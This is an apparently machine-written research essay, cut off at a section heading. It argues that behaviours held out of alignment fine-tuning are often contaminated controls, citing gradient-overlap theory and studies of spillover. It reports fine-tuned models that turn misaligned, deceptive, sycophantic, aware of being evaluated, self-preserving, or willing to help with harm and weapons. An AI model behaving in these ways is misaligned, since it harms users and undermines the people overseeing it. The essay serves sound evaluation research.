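# Estimating the effect of alignment fine-tuning when training also changes the held-out behaviours

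## Background: held-out behaviours as controls and the assumption of no interference

Alignment fine-tuning changes how an already trained language model behaves. Developers train the model on examples of the conduct they want, or reward that conduct when it appears, which adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. To find out whether the fine-tuning worked, researchers measure the model's behaviour before and after. They often also measure behaviours that the fine-tuning data did not address and use these as a baseline, much as a medical trial uses patients who did not get the drug. This comparison is sound only if training on one behaviour does not change the others.

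Suppose a team wants to reduce sycophancy, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) defines as a language model's tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs. The team fine-tunes a model on conversations in which the assistant keeps a correct answer when the user objects. The data do not cover two other faults, refusing harmless requests and inventing citations. Sycophancy is a *trained behaviour*, meaning that the fine-tuning data contain examples or rewards for it. The other two are *held-out behaviours*, which the team measures but does not train on. After the run (one complete fine-tuning of one copy of a starting model), sycophancy has fallen a good deal and the other two faults have fallen a little. The team subtracts the small change from the large one and reports the difference as the effect of its training.

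The grading software, the sampling settings or the wording of the test prompts may have changed between the two measurements. Scores for a behaviour that nobody trained should reflect only these changes, so subtracting the shift in those scores should remove their effect from the estimate. The controls also require no separate run, since one run supplies both them and the treated behaviour.

Such a comparison uses behaviour scores, which summarize how often a model does something under fixed test conditions. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) define two in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They ask the model a question, record its answer and then send a second message. If the first answer was right, the second message proposes a wrong one and asks whether the model is sure. The model's rate of "unsupported yielding", the usual measure of sycophancy, is the share of these questions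 on which it switches to a wrong answer. If the first answer was wrong, the second message supplies a reference note with real evidence, and the model's rate of "rational updating" is the share of these answers that it corrects. A good assistant scores low on yielding and high on updating.

Ma and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, only to keep correct answers under pressure. On EX-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, yielding fell by 32.9 percentage points, while updating, which this training did not target, fell by 53.7. They rightly measured updating as a separate outcome. Had they used it as a control, the subtraction would have given −32.9 − (−53.7) = +20.8, and the training would have appeared to increase yielding. This is an extreme case. On another dataset, TruthfulQA, the same kind of training changed updating by a tenth of a point.

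### Potential outcomes

Statisticians can state the team's assumption exactly in terms of potential outcomes. In *Causal Inference*, Imbens and Rubin (2010) define a *potential outcome* for each pair of a unit and an action as the result that would follow if the unit received that action. Only one of a unit's potential outcomes occurs. A causal effect is a comparison between two of them, so the researcher always has to estimate the missing one from other data, and the team uses held-out behaviours to do this.

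Here the units are behaviours, numbered 1 to n, and the action is training. Let z_i equal 1 if the fine-tuning data train behaviour i and 0 if they do not, and let z = (z_1, …, z_n) be the whole list. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, call such a list the treatment assignment vector. Y_i(z) is the score behaviour i would have after a run with list z. If the team numbers sycophancy 1, needless refusal 2 and invented citations 3, its list is (1, 0, 0). The refusal score it measured after the run is Y_2(1, 0, 0), and the same model's refusal score without the fine-tune is Y_2(0, 0, 0).

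Three behaviours allow 2³ = 8 different lists, so each behaviour has eight potential outcomes. With twenty behaviours, each has more than a million. One run reveals exactly one potential outcome per behaviour.

The usual analysis avoids this explosion by replacing Y_i(z) with Y_i(z_i):

Y_i(z_1, …, z_n) = Y_i(z_i) for every list z.

Under this equation, a behaviour's score depends only on whether the data train that behaviour, not on whether they train the others in the list. Each behaviour therefore has two potential outcomes instead of eight. Y_2(1, 0, 0) and Y_2(0, 0, 0) are equal, so the team can treat the fine-tuned model's refusal score as the score it would have had without any training. Taken literally, the equation also implies that a held-out behaviour's score changes between the two measurements only because of noise or changes in how it is measured.

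This is the assumption of *no interference*. Interference occurs when one unit's outcome depends on the treatment given to another. Among behaviours, it takes the form of *spillover*, in which training on some behaviours changes another. A held-out behaviour changed by spillover is a *contaminated control*, because its score no longer shows what it would have been without training. Statisticians have long worried about interference, but according to the review *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025), serious study of it began only with Hudgens and Halloran (2008) and a few other works.

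Donald Rubin's "stable unit treatment value assumption", or SUTVA, combines no interference with consistency. Ge, Cai and colleagues (2025) explain consistency in *A Review of Causal Decision Making* as the absence of different versions of the same treatment that could lead to different outcomes. *Thoughts on SUTVA (Part I)*, a Harvard blog post, quotes Rubin as saying that these are the two most common ways the assumption fails. Both matter for fine-tuning. Consistency can fail because "training against sycophancy" can mean imitating good answers or learning from pairs of better and worse ones, on a hundred examples or a hundred thousand, and each version may give a different score. A team can deal with this by keeping to one training recipe and describing it, but that does not address interference.

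What counts as one unit is also partly a choice. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured 13 open checkpoints, from raw pretrained models to released assistants, and found that sycophancy covered two behaviours. Deference to a claim in the prompt was present in every pretrained model. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from those models but present in every checkpoint after further training. A team that trains against the second behaviour and holds out the first has to consider spillover between them, but if it treats both as one unit, the same change in the model counts as part of the effect.

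Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort (2026), in *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach*, argue that researchers often take SUTVA for granted although it makes strong claims about how the data arose. *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, reports Spiegelman's view that valid causal estimation mostly does not need the assumption, because researchers can now model spillovers directly. The post agrees, but calls untangling spillovers an ill-posed inverse problem, in which many different patterns fit the same data and researchers must use prior knowledge to choose among them. The two positions are close, because a researcher who drops the assumption must replace it with a model of which units affect which others. For n behaviours, there are n(n − 1) possible effects of one behaviour's training on another's score, but a single run supplies only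 n scores. With three behaviours, a researcher would have to estimate six such effects from three scores, in addition to the effects of training on the trained behaviours themselves.

### Deworming in Kenya

The classic case of interference from outside AI is a school deworming programme. Infected children contaminate soil and water with intestinal worms, so treating one child also protects untreated classmates. *Worms* (Miguel and Kremer, 2004) studied 75 primary schools in western Kenya, where a nonprofit organization phased in treatment by whole school, in random order. Untreated children also benefited, both in the treatment schools and in schools nearby. An independent team later re-analysed the data and corrected several errors. *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas* (Hicks, Kremer and Miguel, 2015) reports the updated results. Moderate and heavy infections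 were 18 percentage points lower among untreated pupils in treatment schools and 9 points lower in schools within three kilometres. The benefit that the original paper found between three and six kilometres no longer appeared after the correction.

Earlier trials had given drug and placebo to pupils in the same school, and so compared treated children with classmates who shared the benefit. *Deworming and Development* (Bundy, Kremer and colleagues, 2009) gives a hypothetical example in which attendance rises by 8 percentage points among treated children and by 4 among their untreated classmates. The measured effect would be 4 points, half the true one. Real placebo groups show signs of this. Miguel and Kremer cite a Jamaican trial in which heavy whipworm infections fell by 95 percent among treated pupils and by 43 percent among pupils on placebo, though the trial had selected heavily infected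 children, some of whom would have improved anyway.

### Many behaviours, one set of parameters

A held-out behaviour is like the untreated classmate, but it is a worse control for two reasons. First, a run produces a single set of parameters, which generate the answers on every test. Training on sycophancy examples can therefore change the sycophancy score only by changing parameters that the refusal test also uses. Second, the researchers in Kenya knew how worms spread and had a map of the schools, so they could look for spillover where it was likely and find that it faded with distance. Nobody has such a map of behaviours before training. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) observes that researchers have repeatedly failed to foresee how models generalize from their training.

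Because behaviours share parameters, fine-tuning can affect any held-out behaviour, but the size of the effect varies. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes four models fine-tuned towards sycophancy. The models became more likely to recognize that they were under evaluation, with a clear increase in three of the four, while several measures of misalignment rose by less than five percentage points. Any one of those misalignment measures would therefore have been a fairly safe control, but evaluation awareness would not have been.

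Recommender systems are a closer parallel than the deworming study in Kenya. In a field experiment on video recommendations, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) considers how data from treated users may enter components that also choose videos for the control group. Control users' recommendations would then shift in the same direction as treated users', and the measured difference would be too small. The direction of the error is known in both of those studies, but not when the controls are held-out behaviours. Training against sycophancy might reduce needless refusals or increase them, and in Ma and colleagues' result on EX-FEVER, a held-out behaviour got worse while the trained one got better.

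Two papers from 2026 work out the consequences for experiments inside one model. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) deals with tests of whether a given document was in a model's training data. The treatment is the inclusion of a document, and the outcome is a score computed from the trained model. If researchers train a separate model for each document and toss a coin to decide whether to include it, the experiment is an ordinary randomized trial and SUTVA holds. If they toss a coin for every document but train only one model on all the selected documents, Even and colleagues class the experiment as a randomized trial with interference, because the shared model connects every document to every other. Randomization still makes the included and excluded documents comparable, but the effect of including one document now depends on which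 others were included. The scores are also no longer independent, so collecting more of them does not guarantee that the estimate approaches the truth.

They address this by assuming that the training algorithm is stable, meaning roughly that no single training point changes the model's performance much. This is often reasonable for one document among many thousands, but much less so for a behaviour, whose examples may make up a large part or all of the fine-tuning data.

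König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, take a wider view. The ideal experiment, in their account, trains many models with a given change to the training recipe and many without it, and compares the average outcomes. Few can afford this for large models, so researchers approximate it, and every approximation saves computation at the price of an assumption. König and colleagues sort these assumptions under four types of validity, which they adapt from the social sciences:

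- *Statistical validity* asks whether a finite, noisy sample gives a reliable estimate. Would the sycophancy result look the same with other test questions or another random seed?
- *Internal validity* asks whether the estimate reflects a genuine causal effect. This is where a contaminated control does its damage.
- *External validity* asks whether the effect carries over to the training recipe of interest, for example to a larger model.
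- *Construct validity* asks whether the treatment and the outcome, as the researchers implemented them, match the question. A test of deference to claims in a prompt may say little about caving in to a user who objects.

One family of approximations, the single-run designs, treats parts of one training run as separate experimental units. To study memorization, researchers compare documents in the training set with documents outside it. This comparison requires exchangeability, meaning that treated and untreated units do not differ systematically. Some studies replace that condition and assume only that both groups would have followed parallel trends without treatment. Others, which study how a model handles pieces of words, compare pieces that narrowly made it into the model's vocabulary with pieces that narrowly missed. The comparison also requires no interference between units. König and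 colleagues consider that assumption strained, because training on one data point changes the parameters that process the next. They add that interference, unlike exchangeability, has received little discussion.

Their examples are documents and pieces of words, but a comparison of trained with held-out behaviours inside one fine-tuned model has the same form, and some of the justifications available to the other designs do not apply. König and colleagues see no threat to statistical validity as long as there are many units, but an alignment evaluation may have only a dozen behaviours, compared with the thousands of documents a memorization study may have. The substitutes for exchangeability also do not help with interference. They make the untreated units a better match for the treated ones, but both come from the same training run. If training has changed the held-out scores, matching cannot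 recover what those scores would have been without it.

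## Why training on one behaviour changes others

Fine-tuning changes a model in many small steps. At each step, the training software computes a gradient, a list of how fast the training objective changes as each parameter increases. It then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that improves the objective. The score on a held-out behaviour also has a gradient, although training never uses it. When the two gradients point partly in the same direction, every step changes both behaviours.

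A small change Δ in the parameters changes a behaviour's score by approximately g · Δ, where g is the gradient of the score. The dot product g · Δ multiplies the matching entries of g and Δ and adds the results.

### An example with two parameters

Take again the team that trains against sycophancy and holds out needless refusal and invented citations. Suppose that its model has only two parameters and that a higher score means better behaviour. The gradients, with invented numbers, are:

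- sycophancy: (1, 0)
- needless refusal: (0.6, 0.8)
- invented citations: (0, 1)

The team wants to raise the sycophancy score by 1. The smallest parameter change that does this is Δ = (1, 0), and gradient descent arrives at this change if the gradients stay constant. The refusal gradient is (0.6, 0.8), so the refusal score rises by 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. The citation score does not change. With citations as the control, the team reports the true effect, 1. With refusal as the control, it reports 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the refusal gradient were (−0.6, 0.8), the refusal score would fall by 0.6 and the team would report 1 + 0.6 = 1.6.

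The change (1, −0.75) would also raise the sycophancy score by 1, and it would leave refusal unchanged, because 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. But it is longer (1.25 instead of 1) and lowers the citation score by 0.75. A real model has billions of parameters, so there are more ways to raise the sycophancy score without affecting either held-out behaviour. Ordinary training does not select for such a change, because its objective does not include those behaviours.

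*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a similar formula for language models, taken from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland. One training step on a prompt x changes the log-probabilities of the first word-piece of the answer to another prompt x′ by roughly −η A K G. Here η is the step size, and A converts changes in the model's raw outputs into changes in log-probability. K multiplies the gradients for x′ by the gradients for x, as the dot product did above, and G is the model's error on the training example. If K is zero, the step changes the log-probabilities for x′ only by an amount of order η².

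That describes one training step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands, and the gradients change along the way. In experiments on 14 language tasks, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning often behaves as if the gradients stayed fixed, provided the task is framed as filling in a missing word. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that K changes during fine-tuning but its direction stays stable. If so, the pattern of which examples affect which others changes less than the size of the effects.

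A developer can also bring the fine-tuned model closer to its linear approximation by penalizing movement away from the original parameters. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) tried this on RoBERTa, a small language model, in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. On a sentiment task, the strongest penalty cut the gap between the model's real outputs and the linear approximation from 2.79 to 1.71, although weak penalties widened it.

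### The tangent-space theorem

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, fine-tuning a model on some inputs must change its outputs on other inputs by at least a certain amount. Their result uses three definitions.

- The *fine-tuning tangent space* contains every parameter change that one can build by adding up multiples of the gradients of the model's outputs on the fine-tuning examples. When the team trains only on sycophancy, it is the line of all multiples of (1, 0).
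- The *spillover loss* is half the average squared change in the model's outputs on a chosen set of evaluation inputs: ½ E‖f_after(x) − f_before(x)‖².
- The *tangent-space overlap*, γ, measures how strongly the evaluation inputs respond to changes in the tangent space. Take any parameter change of length 1 in that space and compute the average squared change it causes in the evaluation outputs, using the gradients at the start of training. The smallest value this can take is γ². Formally, it is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)] restricted to the tangent space, where J(x) holds the derivatives of the outputs on x with respect to the parameters.

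In the invented example, refusal has an overlap of 0.6 with the sycophancy training and a spillover loss of ½ × 0.6² = 0.18. Citations have an overlap of zero.

The theorem concerns gradient descent that fits a few fine-tuning examples exactly and needs only a small edit to do so. It states that

spillover loss ≥ c (γ‖r‖ / σ)².

Here r is the list of errors on the fine-tuning examples before training, so ‖r‖ is the size of the edit. The number σ is the most that a parameter change of length 1 can change the outputs on those examples, and c is a fixed constant. (The original also has a scaling factor for the outputs, set to 1 here.)

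For a linear model the proof takes three steps:

1. Each gradient step is a sum of multiples of the gradients on the fine-tuning examples. The total change Δ therefore lies in the tangent space.
2. To remove the errors, Δ has to change the outputs on those examples by ‖r‖. A change of length ‖Δ‖ can achieve at most σ‖Δ‖, so ‖Δ‖ is at least ‖r‖/σ.
3. By the definition of overlap, Δ changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ²‖Δ‖² in average squared terms. Half of this is the spillover loss, which is therefore at least ½(γ‖r‖/σ)².

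With γ = 0.6 and both ‖r‖ and σ equal to 1, the bound is 0.18, which equals the loss in the example. In a nonlinear model, the gradients change direction during training, so Δ no longer lies entirely in the original tangent space. Awasthi and colleagues show that the resulting errors shrink faster than the edit does, so for a small enough edit the errors cannot cancel the spillover.

Keeping the parameters close to where they started, with a low learning rate, early stopping or a penalty on movement, is not enough to prevent the side effects developers often hope it will limit. The second step of the proof shows that a successful edit requires some minimum movement, which the overlap turns into spillover. Stopping halfway does not correct the comparison either. In the example, sycophancy would improve by 0.5 and refusal by 0.3, so the team would still report 40 percent of the true effect.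 A penalty on movement would favour (1, 0), which changes the refusal control, over the longer change (1, −0.75), which leaves it unchanged. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports a related result from trained models, in which parameter changes of similar length went with very different losses of broad capability.

### Experiments on small models

Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on a linear model, a two-layer network and a model with a single attention layer (the component language models use to combine information from different parts of a text). They trained each model on a mixture of two artificial populations of inputs, A and B. They then fine-tuned it on a few examples from A with altered target values and measured how much its outputs on B changed, averaging over 40 trials.

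In one set of experiments, the inputs from A and B each lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the researchers varied how many directions the two subspaces shared. With 32 fine-tuning examples, spillover in the linear model rose from 0.0026 when the subspaces shared no directions to 0.1555 when they shared all six. In the attention model, it rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493. The tangent-space overlap, computed from the gradients before fine-tuning, rose along with spillover. Penalising parameter movement in the attention model kept the parameters much closer to their starting values, but large overlap still produced large spillover.

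In another set, A and B had the same centre but B was more widely spread, so its inputs lay farther from the fine-tuning examples on average. Spillover rose as B spread out, which shows that distance alone does not prevent it. Distance could still matter when overlap stays the same, but overlap also rose here, because in a linear model the gradient for an input is the input itself, and more widely spread inputs therefore have longer gradients. A team that chooses its held-out behaviours because their test prompts look nothing like the training prompts cannot assume that those behaviours are clean controls.

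The theorem's assumptions do not closely match an alignment fine-tune. It assumes squared loss, few examples and small updates, whereas language models usually train with cross-entropy loss. Awasthi and colleagues call for a more detailed study of real language models. The bound also gives only the size of a change, so a team cannot use it to predict whether a contaminated control will make its estimate too small or too large.

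Because γ depends on the least responsive direction in the tangent space, the bound weakens as the fine-tuning set grows. Suppose the team in the invented example also trains on citations and raises both trained scores by 1. The parameter change is now (1, 1), and refusal rises by 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, more than twice as much as before. But the tangent space is now the whole plane, which includes the direction (0.8, −0.6), along which refusal doesn't change. The overlap is therefore zero, so the theorem no longer provides any guarantee.

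Fine-tuning can also change a held-out behaviour when the two have zero overlap at the start. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) study fine-tunes whose first step barely touches the parameter directions on which a model's safety depends, in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. If the fine-tuning loss curves towards those directions, the training path bends into them. At first, the distance moved along them grows with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of that distance, so the damage grows with the fourth power of time. In the example, a citation score that did not change in the first steps could still change later.

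Springer and colleagues also scored how much of the weight change from each of seven fine-tuning datasets lay in safety-sensitive directions. When training updated all the parameters of two small language models, the score separated the datasets that damaged safety from the benign ones, with one exception. The score did not clearly separate them under LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters.

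### Shared directions in language models

Some of the most direct gradient evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault such as insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. They measured how closely each example's gradient aligned with the gradients of harmful answers unrelated to code. A randomly chosen insecure example aligned more closely than a secure one 60 percent of the time in a Qwen model and 87 percent of the time in a Mistral model, compared with 50 percent by chance. They took these gradients from models already trained on the insecure code, so that training may have caused some of the alignment.

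A second experiment by Reddy and colleagues avoids this problem. They used a separate small model to find the fifth of a large fine-tuning dataset whose gradients aligned most closely with those of unsafe answers, removed it, and trained other models on the rest. The success rate of an automated attack on one Qwen model fell from 47.7 to 37 percent, but only to 47.3 percent when they removed the same amount of data with a filter that judged the text itself. The gradients therefore carried information about side effects that the text filter missed, so gradient overlap could be used in an exposure mapping, a rule that summarizes how much training reached each behaviour.

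The first training step would be an imperfect guide to how fine-tuning changes other behaviours. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) measured how strongly that step pushed a 14-billion-parameter model towards misaligned answers on 75 groups of prompts. This predicted the later movement well, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, but mostly because answers to some prompts shift more easily than others, whatever the training data. The gradient from harmless chat pointed slightly more towards misaligned answers than the gradient from insecure code did.

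Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf also identified a few directions in the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing text) that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, but it also eliminated the narrow behaviour being trained. Removing them from the weight gradient made no difference. In this model, what the behaviours shared was therefore easier to find in the activations than in the gradients.

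Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, examine such sharing across several behaviours. Their main experiments cover five categories of request that a model may refuse: harmful, copyright-infringing, sexually explicit, deceptive, and against platform policy. For each category, they compared the model's activations under instructions that called for refusal with its activations under instructions that called for compliance, and extracted the two directions that captured most of the variation. They then deleted one category's two directions while the model ran, without any training, and recorded how the model's preference for "refuse" over "comply" changed on every category. The table gives the average size of these changes in log-probability.

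| Model | Same category | Other categories, average | Other categories, largest | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 4.61 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 5.11 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 3.20 | 0.021 |

Deleting the directions for one category of refusal affected the other categories, on average, more than 90 percent as strongly as the category itself. A team that used one kind of refusal as the control for another would have subtracted nearly the whole effect. However, the five categories are closely related, since each ends in the same choice between refusing and complying, and deleting directions is cruder than training. Sharma and colleagues found broadly similar patterns for sycophancy and in models of up to 70 billion parameters, but the strength of the patterns varied between model families.

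The amount of overlap between two categories did not reliably predict how much they affected each other, since some pairs with high overlap had almost no effect and some with low overlap had a strong one. The effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, deleting the directions for deceptive requests greatly changed the response to explicit and harmful requests, but deleting the directions for either of those had little effect on the response to deceptive ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a category affects others more when its directions lie close to those that separate refusing from complying. This explanation is unsettled, because in part of their analysis of larger models the categories farther from those directions had the stronger effects.

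Actual training is asymmetric too. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, the effect of training trait B on trait A poorly predicted the effect of training A on B after supervised fine-tuning (rank correlation 0.18), but predicted it better after reinforcement learning (0.56). This need not contradict the gradient account, in which g · h equals h · g. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that the influence of one example on another is symmetric in a single step, but researchers compare completed fine-tunes, and gradients can differ in length.

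Training on one behaviour can change a second more than training on the second changes the first. Suppose the refusal gradient in the invented example were twice as long, (1.2, 1.6). Raising the sycophancy score by 1 would then raise refusal by 1.2, but raising the refusal score by 1 would require a change of only (0.3, 0.4), which would raise sycophancy by 0.3. Over a long training run, curvature can add to this asymmetry. A team that has trained on refusal and seen sycophancy hardly move therefore cannot conclude that refusal can serve as a control when it trains on sycophancy.

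## How far training on one behaviour moves others: the measurements

Shared parameters explain why spillover happens, but its size has to be measured by experiment. The broadest experiments are in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, by June Hunter and colleagues. They trained language models towards one trait at a time, 24 traits in all, and measured all 24 each time. The results form a *spillover matrix*, a table with a row for each trained trait and a column for each measured one. The diagonal cells show how much training on a trait changed that trait, and the other cells show the spillover.

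### Twenty-four traits, three models

The traits come from personality psychology and AI safety. They include cooperation, narcissism, sycophancy, power-seeking and willingness to help a user harm someone. Each trait has 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions, and a separate language model grades the answers from 0 to 100. Hunter and colleagues elicited the traits in four ways:

- a system prompt, which is a standing instruction to show the trait
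- eight example answers placed before the question
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations of the trait
- reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers to each question and the grader's score for the trait serves as the reward

The researchers used the nine-billion-parameter chat model Qwen3.5-9B, its base model, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They applied all four methods to Qwen3.5-9B and three to each of the other two models, for a total of 240 elicitations. In 144 of these, training changed the model's parameters. They ran each elicitation once, with one random seed.

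The spillover from trait A to trait B is the score for B after eliciting A, minus the score for B before. The score takes three steps to compute:

1. Turn each grade s into a fraction, q = (s + 0.5)/101, which always lies strictly between 0 and 1.
2. Take the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and average over the test questions for B.
3. Divide by the standard deviation of the log-odds for single questions, taken over the original model and all the versions of it that the same method produced.

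The second step stretches the ends of the scale. A rise in the grade from 50 to 55 adds 0.20 to the log-odds, while a rise from 90 to 95 adds 0.70. After the third step, a change of 1 is one standard deviation, so these scores do not convert directly into percentage points.

For each successful elicitation, Hunter and colleagues compared the average change in the other 23 traits with the change in the elicited trait, ignoring signs. The median ratio was 0.27, and it stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 across methods, models and directions of change. Elicitations that moved their own trait further also tended to move the others further (rank correlation 0.45). A control that moved this much would make the usual estimate 27 percent too small or too large, depending on which direction the control moved.

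The ratio covers only elicitations that worked. The researchers dropped 24 of the 240 because the target trait moved by less than 0.2. Supervised fine-tuning failed in this way for agreeableness and for caring about the user in two of the three models. Excluding these cases makes sense, since dividing by a number near zero gives a meaningless ratio, but it leaves open how much spillover a weak fine-tune causes relative to its own effect. Noise, by contrast, raises the ratio, because absolute values are never negative and random variation alone would put it above zero. With one seed per elicitation, it is impossible to tell how much of the 0.27 is noise. Another part of the 0.27 is drift that appears whichever trait is trained.

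System prompts and example answers don't change the model's parameters, yet relative to their effect on the target trait, they move other traits about as much as fine-tuning does. The gradient account therefore can't explain all of the spillover. Some of it must come from associations between traits, either already in the model or in the examples themselves.

### Individual cells of the matrix

The ratio of 0.27 is an average over 23 traits, and individual cells can be far larger. The table shows some of the larger ones that Hunter and colleagues highlight. These values are for supervised fine-tuning and are averaged over the three models.

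| Trained trait | Measured trait | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Agreeableness | −2.2 |
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Risk affinity | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |
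| Cooperation | Agreeableness | −0.52 |
| Cooperation | Caring about the user | −0.52 |

Training on 50 demonstrations of cooperation made a model harsher, less caring and more willing to help with harm, which few people would have guessed. Some pairs of behaviours that look closely related hardly affect each other. Training towards narcissism changed spitefulness by only −0.05 and honesty and humility by −0.08, although these traits correlate strongly in people. A researcher who chose a held-out behaviour because it seemed unrelated to the training would therefore have accepted some of the worst controls in the matrix and rejected some of the best.

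Each matrix has 552 cells off the diagonal, so a few would look striking by chance. The increases in harmful traits are unlikely to be chance, because they appeared in all three models. But the three models were trained on the same 50 demonstrations for each trait, so a peculiarity of those demonstrations would show up in all of them.

Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate what the model generalized from what the demonstrations happened to contain, because no written answer shows only one trait. They tried to limit this problem by scoring their reference answers on every other trait and replacing questions that strayed too far. They also warn that some traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, overlap by nature, and that larger models or other training recipes might behave differently. One language model produced all the grades. A second agreed with it closely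 on a sample of 1,200 answers (rank correlation 0.92), but the comparison with human graders was limited to spot checks.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of large spillover is emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer in the data was code with a security flaw that the answer did not mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, which the original model rarely did. They then asked eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A grading model judged 20 percent of the answers misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Some praised Nazi ideology or recommended hiring a killer. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about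 50 percent.

Three comparison datasets did not produce similar misalignment:

- secure code, written in answer to the same 6,000 prompts
- examples of complying with harmful requests, which made the model comply with such requests but did not make it broadly misaligned
- the same insecure code, but with a user who openly asks for it, for instance to teach a class

The secure-code model had as much training, in the same format and on the same subject, so none of these explains the effect. The third dataset contains the same code as the original, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the apparent intent behind an answer as well as its content. This makes it harder to choose a control. Two teams could both train a model to write insecure code and hold out its answers about world rule, and the control could be contaminated for one team and nearly clean for the other because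 of a sentence or two in the prompts.

Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions because they drew interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that a set of 48 questions fixed in advance gave a rate of 6 percent. In percentage points, the spillover was therefore about a quarter of the size of the effect on coding when measured with the eight questions, and less than a tenth when measured with the 48.

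Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on 12 open models with two random seeds, comparing each insecure-code fine-tune with a secure-code fine-tune of the same model. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three others did so with only one seed. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the two fine-tunes on a ten-point scale was 2.06 with one seed and a non-significant 0.99 with the other. Differences this large between seeds are a good reason to treat any single cell of Hunter and colleagues' matrix as provisional.

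Spillover can also appear later than the intended effect of training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training. With one of the seeds, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the coding skill by step 8 of 40, before any misalignment showed, and most of the spillover came while the skill was barely improving. A held-out behaviour could therefore be a fair control if training stops at step 8 but a poor one at step 40. The delay fits Springer and colleagues' curved training paths better than it fits constant gradients. Researchers dispute how often spillover is delayed in this way. Betley and colleagues followed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and concluded that early stopping would not be a simple remedy, because the model's coding skill kept improving after misalignment had begun to rise.

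A low rate on the usual eight questions does not show that other behaviours stayed put, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues found in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Each score is the rise in a behaviour's rate as a share of the room it had left:

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

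Averaged over the models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions but raised discrimination by 0.18 on this scale. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed. The next table gives results for five of the models, averaged over the datasets. Its last column covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

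| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Discrimination | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.698 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.333 | 0.080 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.224 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.000 |

Sycophancy would have been an excellent control in Gemma-3-4B but a terrible one in Ministral-3-14B. In Gemma-4-31B, almost nothing changed except deception. The scale somewhat exaggerates that change because deception was already common before training, with rates between 0.46 and 0.70 across the models, so a score of 0.425 corresponds to a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points. The Ministral-3-14B results are harder to interpret because the model also lost almost seven points on tests of general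 capability, which may account for some of its bad answers. The Qwen3.8-27B results are also harder to interpret because the fine-tuning method reached only part of the model's unusual architecture.

### Sycophancy and refusal

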